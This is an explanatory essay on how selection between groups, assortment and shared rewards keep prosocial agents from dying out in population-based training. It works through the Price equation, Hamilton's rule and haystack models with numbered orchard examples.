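# How selection between groups and selective matching protect prosocial agents in population training

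## How a type that loses in every group can still spread

In population training, a developer trains many artificial agents together, usually neural networks that play a game or carry out a task in groups. In a typical round, a rule known as matchmaking sorts the agents into groups, and each group plays an episode in which each agent collects points. The training program then compares scores across the whole pool, deletes agents from the bottom of the ranking and replaces them with copies of agents from the top, making small random changes to each copy. New groups then form for the next round. In many systems the agents also learn during play, by shifting their behaviour towards whatever earned them reward. The score that decides how many copies an agent leaves is its fitness. The term comes from evolutionary biology, as does most of the theory.

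Copying agents by score causes no special trouble when each agent earns its points alone. In a group, an agent can also gain points from what its companions do, and its score doesn't separate those points from the ones it earned itself.

### The free rider's advantage

Suppose ten agents pick fruit in an orchard watered by a single ditch that keeps silting up. An agent that stops to clear silt picks less fruit, but the whole orchard bears more. The clear ditch is a public good because every agent benefits from it, including those that never clear anything. An agent that clears silt is prosocial, or a helper, and an agent that only picks is selfish. Neither word implies a motive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, biologists apply such labels purely according to how a behaviour affects fitness, which is why they can apply them to insects.

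Suppose a selfish agent scores 1 + 5p and a helper scores 5p, where p is the share of helpers in the group. In a group of ten, each helper raises p by a tenth and so adds half a point to every score, including its own, but it gives up the one point it would have earned by picking. An agent that switches from picking to clearing therefore loses half a point overall, whatever the other nine do. Yet each agent scores 5 if all ten help and only 1 if none does. This is a social dilemma, because each agent gains by not helping but all are worse off if none helps.

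In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) give a cruder example from football, in which a crooked rival manager offers a large bonus to the first player who scores an own goal. Every player might then have a reason to lose the match, even if they know how to win it. They conclude that in such games, training each agent on its own reward will probably turn out badly, and that developers typically need some additional mechanism.

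If matchmaking draws the groups at random, copying agents by individual score reduces the share of helpers over time. Take a large pool in which a share q of the agents are helpers. Helpers and selfish agents alike then have nine groupmates, of whom 9q help on average. A helper averages 0.5 + 4.5q points and a selfish agent 1 + 4.5q, so the selfish agent is half a point ahead at every value of q. Starting from an even split, the averages are 2.75 and 3.25, and one round of copying in proportion to score lowers the share of helpers from 0.50 to 0.46. The next round lowers it further. The average score in the pool is 1 + 4q, so even though the program copies higher scorers more, the average falls from 3 at the even split towards 1 as the helpers disappear.

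The result doesn't depend on these particular payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with pairs, in which two altruists get 11 each, two selfish partners get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish partner gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. If half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish organisms average 12.5. Altruists also do worse at every other starting mix.

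### Two groups of ten

This example uses the orchard scores but groups the agents differently. Twenty agents, half of them helpers, play in two groups of ten, with 8 helpers in the first group and 2 in the second. Each agent leaves as many offspring as it has points.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of helpers before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Score of a helper | 4 | 1 | 3.4 on average |
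| Score of a selfish agent | 5 | 2 | 2.6 on average |
| Offspring of helpers | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Offspring of selfish agents | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| All offspring | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Share of helpers after | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

In both groups, the selfish agents outscore the helpers by one point, and the share of helpers falls. But their share of the whole population rises from 0.50 to 0.57. If the program scales the sixty offspring back down to twenty agents, about eleven of them are helpers, up from ten.

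The last column of the table shows where the gain comes from. Eight of the ten helpers are in the group where everyone scores well, and eight of the ten selfish agents are in the group where everyone scores badly. The average helper therefore scores higher than the average selfish agent, even though each helper scores lower than the selfish agents in its own group.

The example sharpens one that the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson used in *Unto Others* (1998). *The Evolution of Altruism* (Gildenhuys, 2003) reprints their figures. In their version, two groups of 100 have altruist shares of 0.20 and 0.80. Every organism starts from 10 offspring, an altruist gives up 1, and each altruist's help adds 5 offspring in total, spread over the other 99 members. The altruist shares drop to 0.184 and 0.787, but the overall share rises from 0.50 to 0.516. The gain is much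 smaller than in the groups of ten, which are just as lopsided, because help makes less difference to how many offspring a group leaves. The better group of 100 leaves 1,320 offspring against 1,080, about a fifth more, while the better group of ten leaves more than twice as many as the other.

### Simpson's paradox, and what the reversal needs

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association between two variables that emerges, disappears or reverses when the population is divided into parts. The standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where the university as a whole accepted men at a higher rate than women, although researchers could find no bias against women in any single department. Women had applied more often than men to departments with high rejection rates. In the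 orchard, being a helper is negatively associated with leaving offspring within each group, but positively associated with it when the two groups are combined.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a theorem showing that the reversal can happen only if the variable that divides the population is related to both the trait and the outcome. For helpers, this means that the groups must differ in their share of helpers, and that the groups with more helpers must contribute more offspring to the next generation. It's easy to check that both conditions are necessary by removing one at a time.

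If the groups are instead identical, with five helpers in each, helpers score 2.5 and selfish agents 3.5 in every group, and the helpers' overall share falls from 0.50 to 0.42. Total output is still 60, so making the groups lopsided changes the share of offspring that come from helpers but not the total number.

Suppose instead that the groups stay at 8 and 2 helpers, but each group gets ten places in the next generation, whatever its output. The helpers' shares inside the groups are still 0.76 and 0.11, but the groups now count equally, so the overall share falls to 0.44. A developer could build this failure into a training program without noticing, simply by ranking agents only against the others in their own episode. A helper with 4 points then ranks below a selfish agent with 5, and gets no credit for outscoring the selfish agents in other episodes that scored 2.

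Biologists have seen the same pattern in models of microbes. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes a strain whose share falls in every local population but rises overall when the populations pool, because the populations where it was common at the start grew larger.

Gildenhuys objects to the label. Sober and Wilson had explained both the Berkeley figures and the spread of altruism by the unequal totals that departments or groups contribute, and he invents an admissions case to show that this explanation can't be right for Berkeley. His two departments each accept fifty people, one at a rate of 40 per cent and the other at 60, yet the combined figures are 56 men and 44 women. He is right that a reversal can occur with equal totals, but his departments still differ in their rates of acceptance, and the theorem requires a difference in rates. When two groups start at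 the same size, the one with the higher rate also contributes the larger total, so the label still fits the orchard example.

### From Darwin's tribes to multilevel selection

Darwin described this idea in *The Descent of Man*, first published in 1871. He thought that within a tribe, a man who would rather die than betray his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature", so it was hard to see how natural selection could make such men more common. But he also thought that a tribe with many members who were ready to aid one another would be victorious over most other tribes. He gave other reasons why the virtues first became common inside a tribe: people learn that aid usually brings aid in return, and they care a great deal about praise and blame.

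*Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (Wilson and Wilson, 2008) describes how some later biologists overlooked selection within groups and assumed that evolution produces whatever is good for the group. In a 1962 book, V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food. He knew that this required selection between groups and that selection within groups would often oppose it, but he assumed that selection between groups would usually be stronger.

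Biologists reacted against group selection in the 1960s. In his 1966 book, George Williams accepted the logic but denied that it mattered much in nature, writing that "group-related adaptations do not, in fact, exist". John Maynard Smith reached a similar conclusion. The main worry was what Richard Dawkins later called subversion from within. A single selfish mutant in a group of altruists outbreeds them, and because organisms reproduce much faster than groups do, selfishness should take over before selection between groups can reverse it. William Hamilton had also offered a rival explanation in 1964, showing that altruism can spread when it benefits relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes.

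The idea of selection between groups slowly returned as multilevel selection, which treats evolutionary change as the sum of changes within and between groups. Wilson and Wilson, who advocate this view, argue that the early models were biased against it because they let groups differ only through random sampling. In later simulations, agents with limited movement and plausible behaviour form patches that differ far more. In one, consumers that breed as fast as possible outcompete their prudent neighbours locally, but then destroy their own food supply and die out, and the prudent consumers persist in the population as a whole.

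Researchers still dispute how much the revival added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the newer models of group selection are mathematically equivalent to Hamilton's kin selection in most cases and perhaps in all. Gildenhuys objects that Sober and Wilson's calculation uses only the fitness of altruists and selfish organisms in each setting, never the fitness of a group, and that their groups don't produce further groups, since the members pool and mix each time. This seems fair as a description of the model, but it has less force against population training, where a developer can write a program that copies whole groups.

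### Three routes to protection

A developer who wants to keep helpers in the population through rounds of copying can change how the program allocates copies, which agents interact, or what reward they learn from. Researchers often fail to distinguish these methods, partly because several systems use more than one.

Selection between groups works through the copying step. Suppose the program sets every agent's fitness to its group's average score, which in the example is 4.2 for the first group and 1.8 for the second. Agents then can't outdo their group-mates, so the shares of helpers inside the groups stay at 0.80 and 0.20, and the overall share rises to 0.62 instead of 0.57. This also works with random groups, as long as chance gives some of them a larger share of helpers than others. Less drastic versions leave some competition inside the groups and rely on the difference in output between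 groups to outweigh it.

Assortment is the tendency of agents to meet their own type more often than chance would give. It works through matchmaking, so the program can still copy agents by individual score across the whole pool. In the groups of 8 and 2, the average helper has 5.8 helpers among its nine companions, and the average selfish agent has 3.2. With those numbers, the scoring rule gives averages of 3.4 and 2.6, the same as in the table, without using how much each group produced. This is a small example of the equivalence between group selection and kin selection, which count the same births in two ways. The two routes still need separate names because changing the matchmaking is different from changing the copying rule, and either change can fail while the other works.

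Kinship is the usual source of assortment in nature, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any source can let altruism spread. A gene that made animals altruistic and also drew them to a particular feeding ground would bring altruists together without their recognising one another. Hamilton's rule and the Price equation specify how much assortment altruists need, given the costs and benefits of helping and the make-up of groups.

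Rewards that include others' gains change what an agent learns to do. Let an agent's reward be its own points plus some weight w times the points of its nine companions. An agent that clears the ditch loses half a point on balance and brings its companions 4.5 points between them, so once w is above one ninth, clearing the ditch raises the agent's reward, even in a random group and even if the program never copies anyone. Sharing rewards can make learning harder, though. Du and colleagues explain that when a whole team learns from a single common reward, an agent can hardly tell whether its own action or a teammate's earned the points, and some agents grow idle.

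Such a reward also faces the original problem if the program copies agents according to their own points and lets w mutate. In random groups, an agent whose w has dropped to zero learns to pick fruit while others clear the ditch, scores half a point more on average than they do, and leaves more copies. The developer can prevent this by fixing w by hand. Otherwise, the generous reward is a kind of helping, so it needs assortment or selection between groups to survive.

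## Theory: how much assortment helping needs

In the orchard example, helping became more common when the groups had 8 and 2 helpers, and less common when groups were drawn at random. We can find the threshold between those cases with a little algebra, starting from an equation that George Price published in 1970. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) stresses that the Price equation is an identity. It holds for any pair of parent and offspring generations, because it only sorts births that have already happened.

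### The Price equation for groups

Suppose that all groups are the same size and that every copy is exact. Then:

mean fitness × change in helper share = between-group covariance + average within-group covariance

A covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and it equals the average product of their deviations from their means. The left side is the change in the helpers' share of the pool over one round of copying, multiplied by the average number of copies per agent. The first term on the right is the covariance between each group's share of helpers and its members' average fitness. It is positive if groups with more helpers leave more copies. The second term is the covariance within each group between an agent's type (1 for a helper, 0 for a selfish agent) and its fitness, averaged over the groups. It is negative if selfish agents outscore the helpers in their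 own group.

In the two-group example, the helper shares lie 0.3 above and below their mean of 0.5, and the groups' average fitnesses of 4.2 and 1.8 lie 1.2 above and below their mean of 3. The between-group covariance is therefore 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. Within each group, helpers score one point less than non-helpers, and multiplying this difference by the two types' shares gives a covariance of −1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16. The two covariances sum to 0.20, and dividing by the mean fitness of 3 gives 0.067, which is the rise in the helpers' overall share from 0.50 to 0.57.

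*The Price Equation Program* also describes the two terms as the change due to selection between groups and the change due to selection within groups. If copying is inexact, as when a training program mutates its agents, the equation needs another term for the difference between parents and their copies.

A positive first term is a sign of helping only when the second term is negative. Suppose some agents pick faster than others, which earns them an extra point and does nothing for anyone else. Groups with many fast pickers then have higher averages, so the between-group covariance is positive even though no agent has helped another.

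"Group fitness" here also means only the average fitness of the members. *The role of the ecological scaffold* distinguishes this sense from a second one, in which a group's fitness is its ability to reproduce as a group. Gildenhuys found this second sense missing from Sober and Wilson's model. It would apply to a training program that copied whole teams, but everything below uses the first sense.

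### The threshold for a shared benefit

A helper bears a cost c and creates a benefit b that all n members of its group, including the helper, share equally. Economists call this a linear public good. In the orchard, c is 1, b is 5 and n is 10.

Each extra helper raises its group's total by b − c, so a group's average score rises with its share of helpers at the rate b − c. The between-group covariance is therefore b − c times the variance of the helper share between groups. Inside a group, every member gets an equal share of the benefit, so helpers score c less than non-helpers, whatever the size of b. The within-group covariance is therefore −c times the variance inside the group. Hamilton cites Sewall Wright's earlier form of this point, that a general advantage to a group can't change the course of selection inside it.

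The variance between groups and the average variance within them add up to the total variance. Adding the two terms of the Price equation therefore gives b times the between-group variance, minus c times the total variance. Write F for the share of all variation that lies between groups. Helpers then gain ground if

bF > c

In the two-group example, the between-group variance is 0.09 and the total is 0.25, so F is 0.36 and bF is 1.8, above the cost of 1. Population geneticists call this ratio F_ST. In *Why cultural distance can promote*, Beheim and Bell (2024) credit Hamilton with showing that it sets the threshold for altruism when costs and benefits are additive. They also point out that the overall share of helpers makes no difference in this case, so two populations with the same F are equally favourable to helping whether helpers make up a tenth of the pool or half of it.

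F depends partly on group size, so it's useful to separate out relatedness, r, which measures how much more alike two different group-mates are than two random members of the population. Pick an agent from a group, put it back, and pick again. With probability 1/n the second pick is the same agent, which matches itself perfectly. Otherwise it is a group-mate, and the match is r on average. Therefore

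F = r + (1 − r)/n

One can also calculate r directly from agents' companions. In the two-group example, the average helper had 5.8 helpers among its nine companions, and the average selfish agent had 3.2. The difference is 2.6 out of nine, so r is about 0.29. With this r, the formula gives F = 0.36, as it should.

Hamilton's rule is the same condition with the helper's own slice of the benefit moved to the other side. A helper gets back b/n of what it creates, so its net cost is C = c − b/n, and the other members together receive B = b(n − 1)/n. Substituting the formula for F into bF > c and rearranging gives

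rB > C

In the orchard, C is 0.5 and B is 4.5, so helping spreads when r is above one ninth. This is also the threshold for w, the weight an agent had to give its companions' points before clearing the ditch raised its reward. Hamilton's calculation weights help to others by r, just as such an agent would weight its companions' points by w. Here, though, no agent values anything, and r only describes who meets whom.

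The derivation does not require group-mates to be family. *The purpose of adaptation* defines cost, benefit and relatedness statistically. The cost is the effect of an individual's own character on its fitness, with its partner's character held fixed. The benefit is the effect of the partner's character on the individual's fitness, with the individual's own character held fixed. Relatedness is the association between the two characters.

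The table gives the r that helping needs when b is 2 and c is 1.

| Group size n | Net cost to the helper, C | Total benefit to the others, B | r needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.49 |

The F needed is 0.5 in every row, since c/b is 0.5. The r needed rises towards 0.5 as groups grow, because a helper in a large group gets back almost nothing of what it gives. These levels are hard to reach when helpers are rare. Even if almost all agents in the pool were selfish, a helper in a group of 64 would need about 31 helpers among its 63 companions, and a helper in a group of four would need one among its three.

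### Why chance differences between groups are not enough

Random groups do differ from one another, and a few of them will happen to be rich in helpers. It's tempting to hope that these lucky groups could carry helping through the population, and the formula for F shows why they can't. In a large pool with random matchmaking, group-mates are no more alike than anyone else, so r is 0 and F is 1/n. Helping then spreads only if

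b/n > c

Here b/n is the helper's own share of the benefit it creates, so random groups favor helping only when b/n exceeds c. A linear public good is a social dilemma only when b/n is below c, so random groups never protect helping in such a dilemma.

In the orchard at an even split, with random groups of ten, only a tenth of the total variance of 0.25 lies between groups. The between-group term is 4 × 0.025 = 0.10, and the within-group term is −0.225. Their sum is −0.125, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 3 gives about −0.04, which is the earlier fall from 0.50 to 0.46. Selection between random groups therefore favours helpers, but it is less than half as strong as the selection against them within groups. Larger groups weaken it further, because large random samples resemble one another.

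Small pools are slightly worse for helpers than this, because an agent can't be its own companion. Suppose a pool of ten helpers and ten selfish agents is divided at random into two groups of ten. A helper's nine companions come from the other nine helpers and the ten selfish agents, while a selfish agent's come from the ten helpers and the other nine selfish agents. On average, a helper has about 4.3 helpers among its companions and a selfish agent has about 4.7, so r is about −0.05. Helping then spreads only if b is more than 19 times c, compared with ten times in a large pool.

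Scoring every agent by its group's average avoids the problem because it removes the within-group term. The between-group term of 0.10 remains, so the helpers' share rises by about 0.03 even in random groups. Helping now raises the helper's own fitness, the score that the program uses for copying, by (b − c)/n, or 0.4.

Biologists call helping weakly altruistic if the helper gets back more than it gives up (b/n > c) and strongly altruistic if it gets back less (b/n < c). Some hold that weak altruism isn't altruism, since it evolves in random groups as any behavior that benefits the agent would. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, disagree, because a weak altruist still scores below every selfish member of its own group and gives each of them as much benefit as it keeps. Weak altruists can also score lower than selfish agents across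 the whole population. If every group contains exactly one helper, every selfish agent shares a group with a helper, but no helper shares one with another helper, so selfish agents score higher by c, however large b is. Whether b/n exceeds c decides the outcome only when groups form at random.

### Assortment between helpers and help

Fletcher and Doebeli argue that all the standard explanations of altruism depend on one requirement. They split an agent's payoff into what it gets from its own behaviour and what it gets from the behaviour of others, which they call its interaction environment. A strong altruist's own behaviour lowers its payoff, so it can do better than a selfish agent only if it receives more help from others than the selfish agent does, on average over the whole population. In the extreme case where helpers meet only helpers, helping spreads whenever its benefit b exceeds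 its cost c.

Fletcher and Doebeli's inequality is the one derived above, but their r is F in the notation used here, because it includes the helper among the recipients of its own help. In the two-group example, it is 6.8/10 − 3.2/10 = 0.36.

They then separate assortment from kinship with a thought experiment. Some bacteria can make a useful enzyme in two ways, one switched on by gene A and the other by gene B, and no viable cell carries both genes. An experimenter always pairs A carriers with B carriers, and non-producers with each other. Both genes spread and the non-producers die out, although no producer ever helps another carrier of its own gene.

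The argument even extends to suicidal help. Suppose each carrier dies with probability s to release the enzyme, before it has reproduced. Its expected payoff is (1 − s)sb, the product of its chance of surviving, its partner's chance of dying, and the benefit b. Helping spreads if this payoff exceeds what the non-producers get from one another. The setup is admittedly very artificial, but it establishes the logical point that helpers need to receive help, whether or not that help comes from copies of the same gene.

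The random-group result assumed that agents help or don't help regardless of who they are with, so it need not hold for agents that respond to what others do. The strategy tit-for-tat, for example, helps on the first move and then copies its partner's last move. Suppose agents meet in random pairs for five moves, and each act of help takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 3. Two tit-for-tat players help each other on every move and score 10 each. Against a selfish partner, tit-for-tat helps only once, so it scores −1 and the partner scores 3. Two selfish agents score 0. If half the pool plays tit-for-tat and the rest are selfish, tit-for-tat players average 4.5 and selfish agents average 1.5.

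The pairing is random, so r between the types is 0. But a tit-for-tat player receives 2.5 acts of help on average and a selfish agent receives 0.5, so there is strong assortment between helping and being helped. Tit-for-tat creates this assortment by responding to what its partners do. With these payoffs, however, it does better than selfishness only when it makes up more than an eighth of the pool. Below that level, its players lose more to selfish partners than they gain from one another, so the strategy would need some assortment in the pairing to spread.

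Fletcher and Doebeli say their account doesn't explain where assortment comes from, and they regard explaining its origin as the real problem. Limited movement, kin recognition and conditional behaviour are possible sources.

Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013), in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, contest the assortment requirement. They argue that strong altruism can evolve with almost no kin structure where the environment makes selfish individuals compete with one another. In terms of bF > c, this looks like a change in the payoffs. If selfish agents lose points to each other, selfishness gains them less than c, and helpers need less assortment to make up the difference. Developers therefore have to measure c in the environment where the agents compete.

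### One theory or two

Adding up selection between and within groups gives the same inequality as Hamilton's rule, the central result of kin selection. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists consider kin and multilevel selection formally equivalent, although the number of dissenters has grown. Both theories require altruists to meet other altruists. In multilevel terms, this assortment makes each group more uniform, which leaves less variation for selection within it, while in kin selection terms it directs help towards individuals who also help. *Price's equation made clear* describes Price's equation as the formal foundation of both theories.

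Even researchers who accept the equivalence disagree about which description to use. West, Griffin and Gardner wrote *Social semantics* in reply to D. S. Wilson, who had accused them of three errors about group selection. They argued that 45 years of research favoured kin selection, because its methods are more tractable and easier to apply to particular organisms. They also thought the group approach had caused confusion and wasted effort. Supporters of group selection answer that averaging fitness across groups hides the selection between them, so a trait that lost inside every group and spread only through that selection can look individually advantageous.

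E. O. Wilson, D. S. Wilson's co-author on the paper discussed in the previous section, later rejected inclusive fitness, the quantity that Hamilton's rule adds up, as a useful way of thinking. In an article for ProSocial World (2012), D. S. Wilson recalls that this rejection was new, but that his colleague had always been receptive to multilevel selection.

Part of this is a dispute about how to count benefits. Fletcher and Doebeli point out that one can count a benefit when it leaves the giver or when it reaches the receiver, and that both methods give the same answer as long as they are not combined. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, examine a recent proposal that does combine them, crediting an individual with both the help it gives to relatives and the help it receives from them. For full siblings, whose relatedness is one half, this double counting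 implies that altruism spreads whenever b exceeds c, but the correct condition is that half of b exceeds c.

There is also a substantive objection. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), van Veelen, who calls himself a group selection agnostic, argues that both camps are wrong to accept that the two approaches are equivalent. He distinguishes kin selection, a process in which individuals meet relatives more often than they would by chance, from Hamilton's rule, a formula that may or may not predict the direction of selection. If the effects of helping are linear, the formula can predict correctly even where assortment has nothing to do with descent. If they aren't, it can fail even among true relatives.

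For fixed types sharing a linear public good, then, the theories agree on which agents spread. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) reaches the same boundary by analysing when a rare altruistic gene can invade a population divided into groups. The condition is exactly Hamilton's rule when fitness is linear and a more general one otherwise. The paper also finds that one of the most widely used methods of analysing kin selection gives wrong results in some biologically relevant cases.

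### When benefits don't simply add up

Many jobs are worth little until enough agents do them. Suppose the orchard has a sluice gate that takes two agents to lift, and agents work in pairs. A helper spends 1 point trying. A lone helper achieves nothing, but if both agents help, each gains 3 points.

To cover such cases, van Veelen adds an interaction benefit, d, that an individual receives only if both it and its partner help. With q again as the share of helpers in the pool, helping then spreads if

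rb + d[r + (1 − r)q] > c

This is a form of what he calls Queller's rule. The expression in square brackets is the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper. For the sluice gate, b is 0, d is 3 and c is 1, so helping spreads only if that chance is above one third. When pairs are random, helpers spread if they make up more than a third of the pool and decline if they make up less. If r is 0.2, the threshold falls to a sixth. If r is above one third, helping can spread from any starting level.

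So the random-group result depends on benefits being additive. With the sluice gate, random matching sustains helping once it's common, and assortment mainly matters for making it common in the first place. The sluice gate is also a milder problem than the ditch, since an agent whose partner helps does better by helping too. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

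Defenders of the classical rule reply that rb > c always predicts the direction of selection correctly if b and c are regression coefficients, the values that best fit the observed fitnesses. Van Veelen agrees, but objects that the coefficients then no longer describe the game. In random pairs at the sluice gate, the fitted c is 1 − 3q, where q is the share of the pool that helps. It is 0.7 when a tenth of the pool helps and −0.5 when half does, although a helper gives up one point in both cases. He adds that a simpler rule with no social term would get the direction right in the same way. He concludes that "does Hamilton's rule hold?" is a badly posed question, and that researchers should ask what form the fitness function takes.

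Wild and West accept that the coefficients can depend on average behaviour, but deny that this makes inclusive fitness useless. Their method for pairs splits the interaction benefit equally between actor and recipient. Without their terms for local competition, their condition is van Veelen's with q fixed at one half. It predicts which type will be more common in the long run when selection is weak, whereas van Veelen's rule gives the direction of the next step from the present mix. In the sluice gate example, Wild and West's condition favours helping even in random pairs. But if a developer's pool starts with very few helpers, van Veelen's rule is more urgent, because the helpers may disappear before the long-run prediction applies.

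Experiments can avoid the difficulty by making rewards additive, as Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) did for simulated robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. In the tasks developers care about, rewards often won't be additive.

More assortment can even hurt helpers. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* notes that it is enough to stabilise helping in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player version of the ditch problem, but not in every two-player game. Beheim and Bell likewise find that a higher F can speed or slow the spread of traits that benefit the group, depending on the payoffs. In the formula above, assortment hurts helpers while they are rare if b + d is below zero, because a helper then scores less beside another helper than beside a selfish agent, as when two diggers get in each other's way.

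Selection between groups has a similar limit. *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney, 2018) models individuals who compete within groups, and groups that copy themselves faster when their members' average payoff is higher. Where all-helper groups have the highest average payoff, strong enough selection between groups can produce them. But where the best groups mix helpers and non-helpers, the population always settles with fewer helpers than the best mix, even as selection between groups becomes infinitely stronger than selection within them. If the best mix is half and half, cooperation doesn't survive.

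## Theory: how groups must form, compete and mix

The condition bF > c applies to a single round of copying, with F measured at the start of that round. Helpers keep gaining only if F stays high enough, which depends on what happens to the groups between rounds.

### Sealed groups decay from inside

The two orchard groups from the earlier example start with 8 and 2 helpers, and after one round of copying they contain 42 and 18 agents. In this hypothetical case, the program then leaves the groups sealed, so offspring stay in their parents' group. The scoring rule stays the same, and the groups grow without limit.

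| Round | Helper share, first group | Helper share, second group | First group's share of all agents | Overall helper share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The overall share of helpers rises for three rounds because the first group makes up more and more of the population. By then the group is almost the whole population and has little room left to grow, while its selfish members still outscore its helpers. With b = 5 and c = 1, the share of helpers rises only when F is above 0.2. When groups are weighted by size, F is 0.36 at the start, 0.22 after two rounds and 0.08 after three, so the share starts to fall in the fourth round.

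One remedy is to pool the agents and form new groups every round. If the new groups always differ enough in composition to keep F at 0.36, the overall share rises from 0.50 to 0.57, 0.63, 0.68 and then 0.73. Pooling alone does not produce this rise. If matchmaking assigns the agents to random groups of ten after the first round, the share falls from 0.57 back to 0.53.

Another remedy is to copy whole groups. If the program copies each group in proportion to its average score and reproduces its members exactly, the share rises from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.71 and 0.76, then levels off at 0.80. That is the share in the best group, and exact copying never creates a better one.

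### The haystack model

John Maynard Smith's haystack model of 1964 alternates between isolating groups of mice and mixing them. One mated female colonises each haystack in a field, and her descendants breed inside it for several generations. Then the mice leave, mix and found new colonies. Maynard Smith assumed that if a haystack started with any selfishness in it, selfish mice would replace every altruist before the mice left. A purely altruistic haystack would send out more mice than any other.

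The arithmetic is easier with copied agents than with mating mice. Let two agents, picked at random from a large pool, found each group, and let an all-helper group send out R times as many agents as any other. If q is the share of helpers in the pool, a fraction q² of the groups are all-helper, and the new share of helpers is

Rq² / [1 + (R − 1)q²]

The helpers' share grows from its starting level q only if q is above 1/(R − 1). With R = 5, helpers spread if they start above a quarter of the pool and disappear if they start below it. If each group had a single founder, every group would be all helpers or all non-helpers, and helpers would spread from any starting level. With ten founders and an even split, only one group in 1,024 is all helpers, and the helpers' share falls to about 0.5 per cent in a single cycle.

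The result depends heavily on the number of founders, but also on the assumption that selfish agents completely take over any mixed group, which makes a group with nine helpers in ten worth no more than a group with none. Suppose instead that each group starts with six random founders and changes according to the orchard's scoring rule. Each helper gets back 5/6 of a point for the point it gives up, so this is a social dilemma at the start, and one round of copying lowers the helpers' share from 0.50 to 0.49. If the groups stay sealed for four rounds before pooling, however, the share is 0.51, and after five rounds it is 0.55. Only one group in 64 starts with all helpers, but these groups grow fivefold every round, while selfish agents slow the growth of mixed groups.

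The earlier result that random groups never protect helping in a linear social dilemma holds only for groups that last one round. Groups sealed for several rounds can protect helping, but only if the best groups have room to keep growing and there are enough helpers at the start to fill some groups entirely. If helpers start at 10% of the pool, four sealed rounds cut their share to 5%, compared with 9% after one round.

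### Groups that split

*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models a population in which groups also reproduce. At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring joins the same group. When a group has reached its maximum size, it usually loses a random member. Occasionally it splits in two instead, and another group, chosen at random, is removed to keep the number of groups constant. Selfish individuals reproduce faster than helpers inside a group, but groups of helpers fill up and split sooner.

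Traulsen and Nowak ask what happens to a single helper in an otherwise selfish population. Some change that made no difference to payoffs would still have a small chance of taking over by luck, equal to one divided by the population size. Selection favours helping if the helper's chance is better than that. For m groups of at most n members, the condition is

b/c > 1 + n/m

Here b is the total benefit to the *other* members of the group and c is the helper's net cost, so they correspond to B and C in Hamilton's rule above. The formula assumes weak selection (payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces), rare splits and many groups.

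We can recover it by following the helper's descendants. Because splits are so rare, the descendants either take over their own group or die out long before the group divides. Inside the group, a helper trails its selfish companions by c + b/(n − 1), since they benefit from its help and it doesn't, and its descendants have to displace n − 1 rivals. If they manage this, their group outscores an all-selfish group by b − c per member, and it has m − 1 rival groups to displace. When selection is weak, each advantage or disadvantage counts in proportion to the number of rivals, so helping is favoured if

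(b − c)(m − 1) > c(n − 1) + b

This simplifies to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which is close to Traulsen and Nowak's formula when m is large. The table applies both versions to a population of 200.

| Groups | Members per group | b/c needed, using n/m | b/c needed, using n/(m − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 50 | 13.50 | 26.00 |

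Many small groups are much better for helpers than a few large ones. In the orchard, each group has ten members and the ratio of benefit to net cost is 9. The simple formula requires a ratio of only 6 with two groups, which would allow helping, but two groups is outside the range where the formula is valid. The exact version requires a ratio of 11 with three groups and 6 with four, so the orchard needs at least four groups to allow helping.

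Migration raises the bar. If newborns sometimes move to another group, the condition becomes roughly

b/c > 1 + n/m + (migration probability / splitting probability)

The last term is approximately the number of migrations per split. In the orchard with twenty groups, helping can persist with up to about seven. The migration rate therefore matters relative to how often groups split, and a low rate does not protect helping if splits are even rarer.

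Even when these conditions favour a helper, it could nearly always fail to take over, because in a population of 200 "favoured" means only that its chance is better than 1 in 200. And a training program that deletes its lowest scorers every round applies strong selection, so a lone helper may almost never take over its own group.

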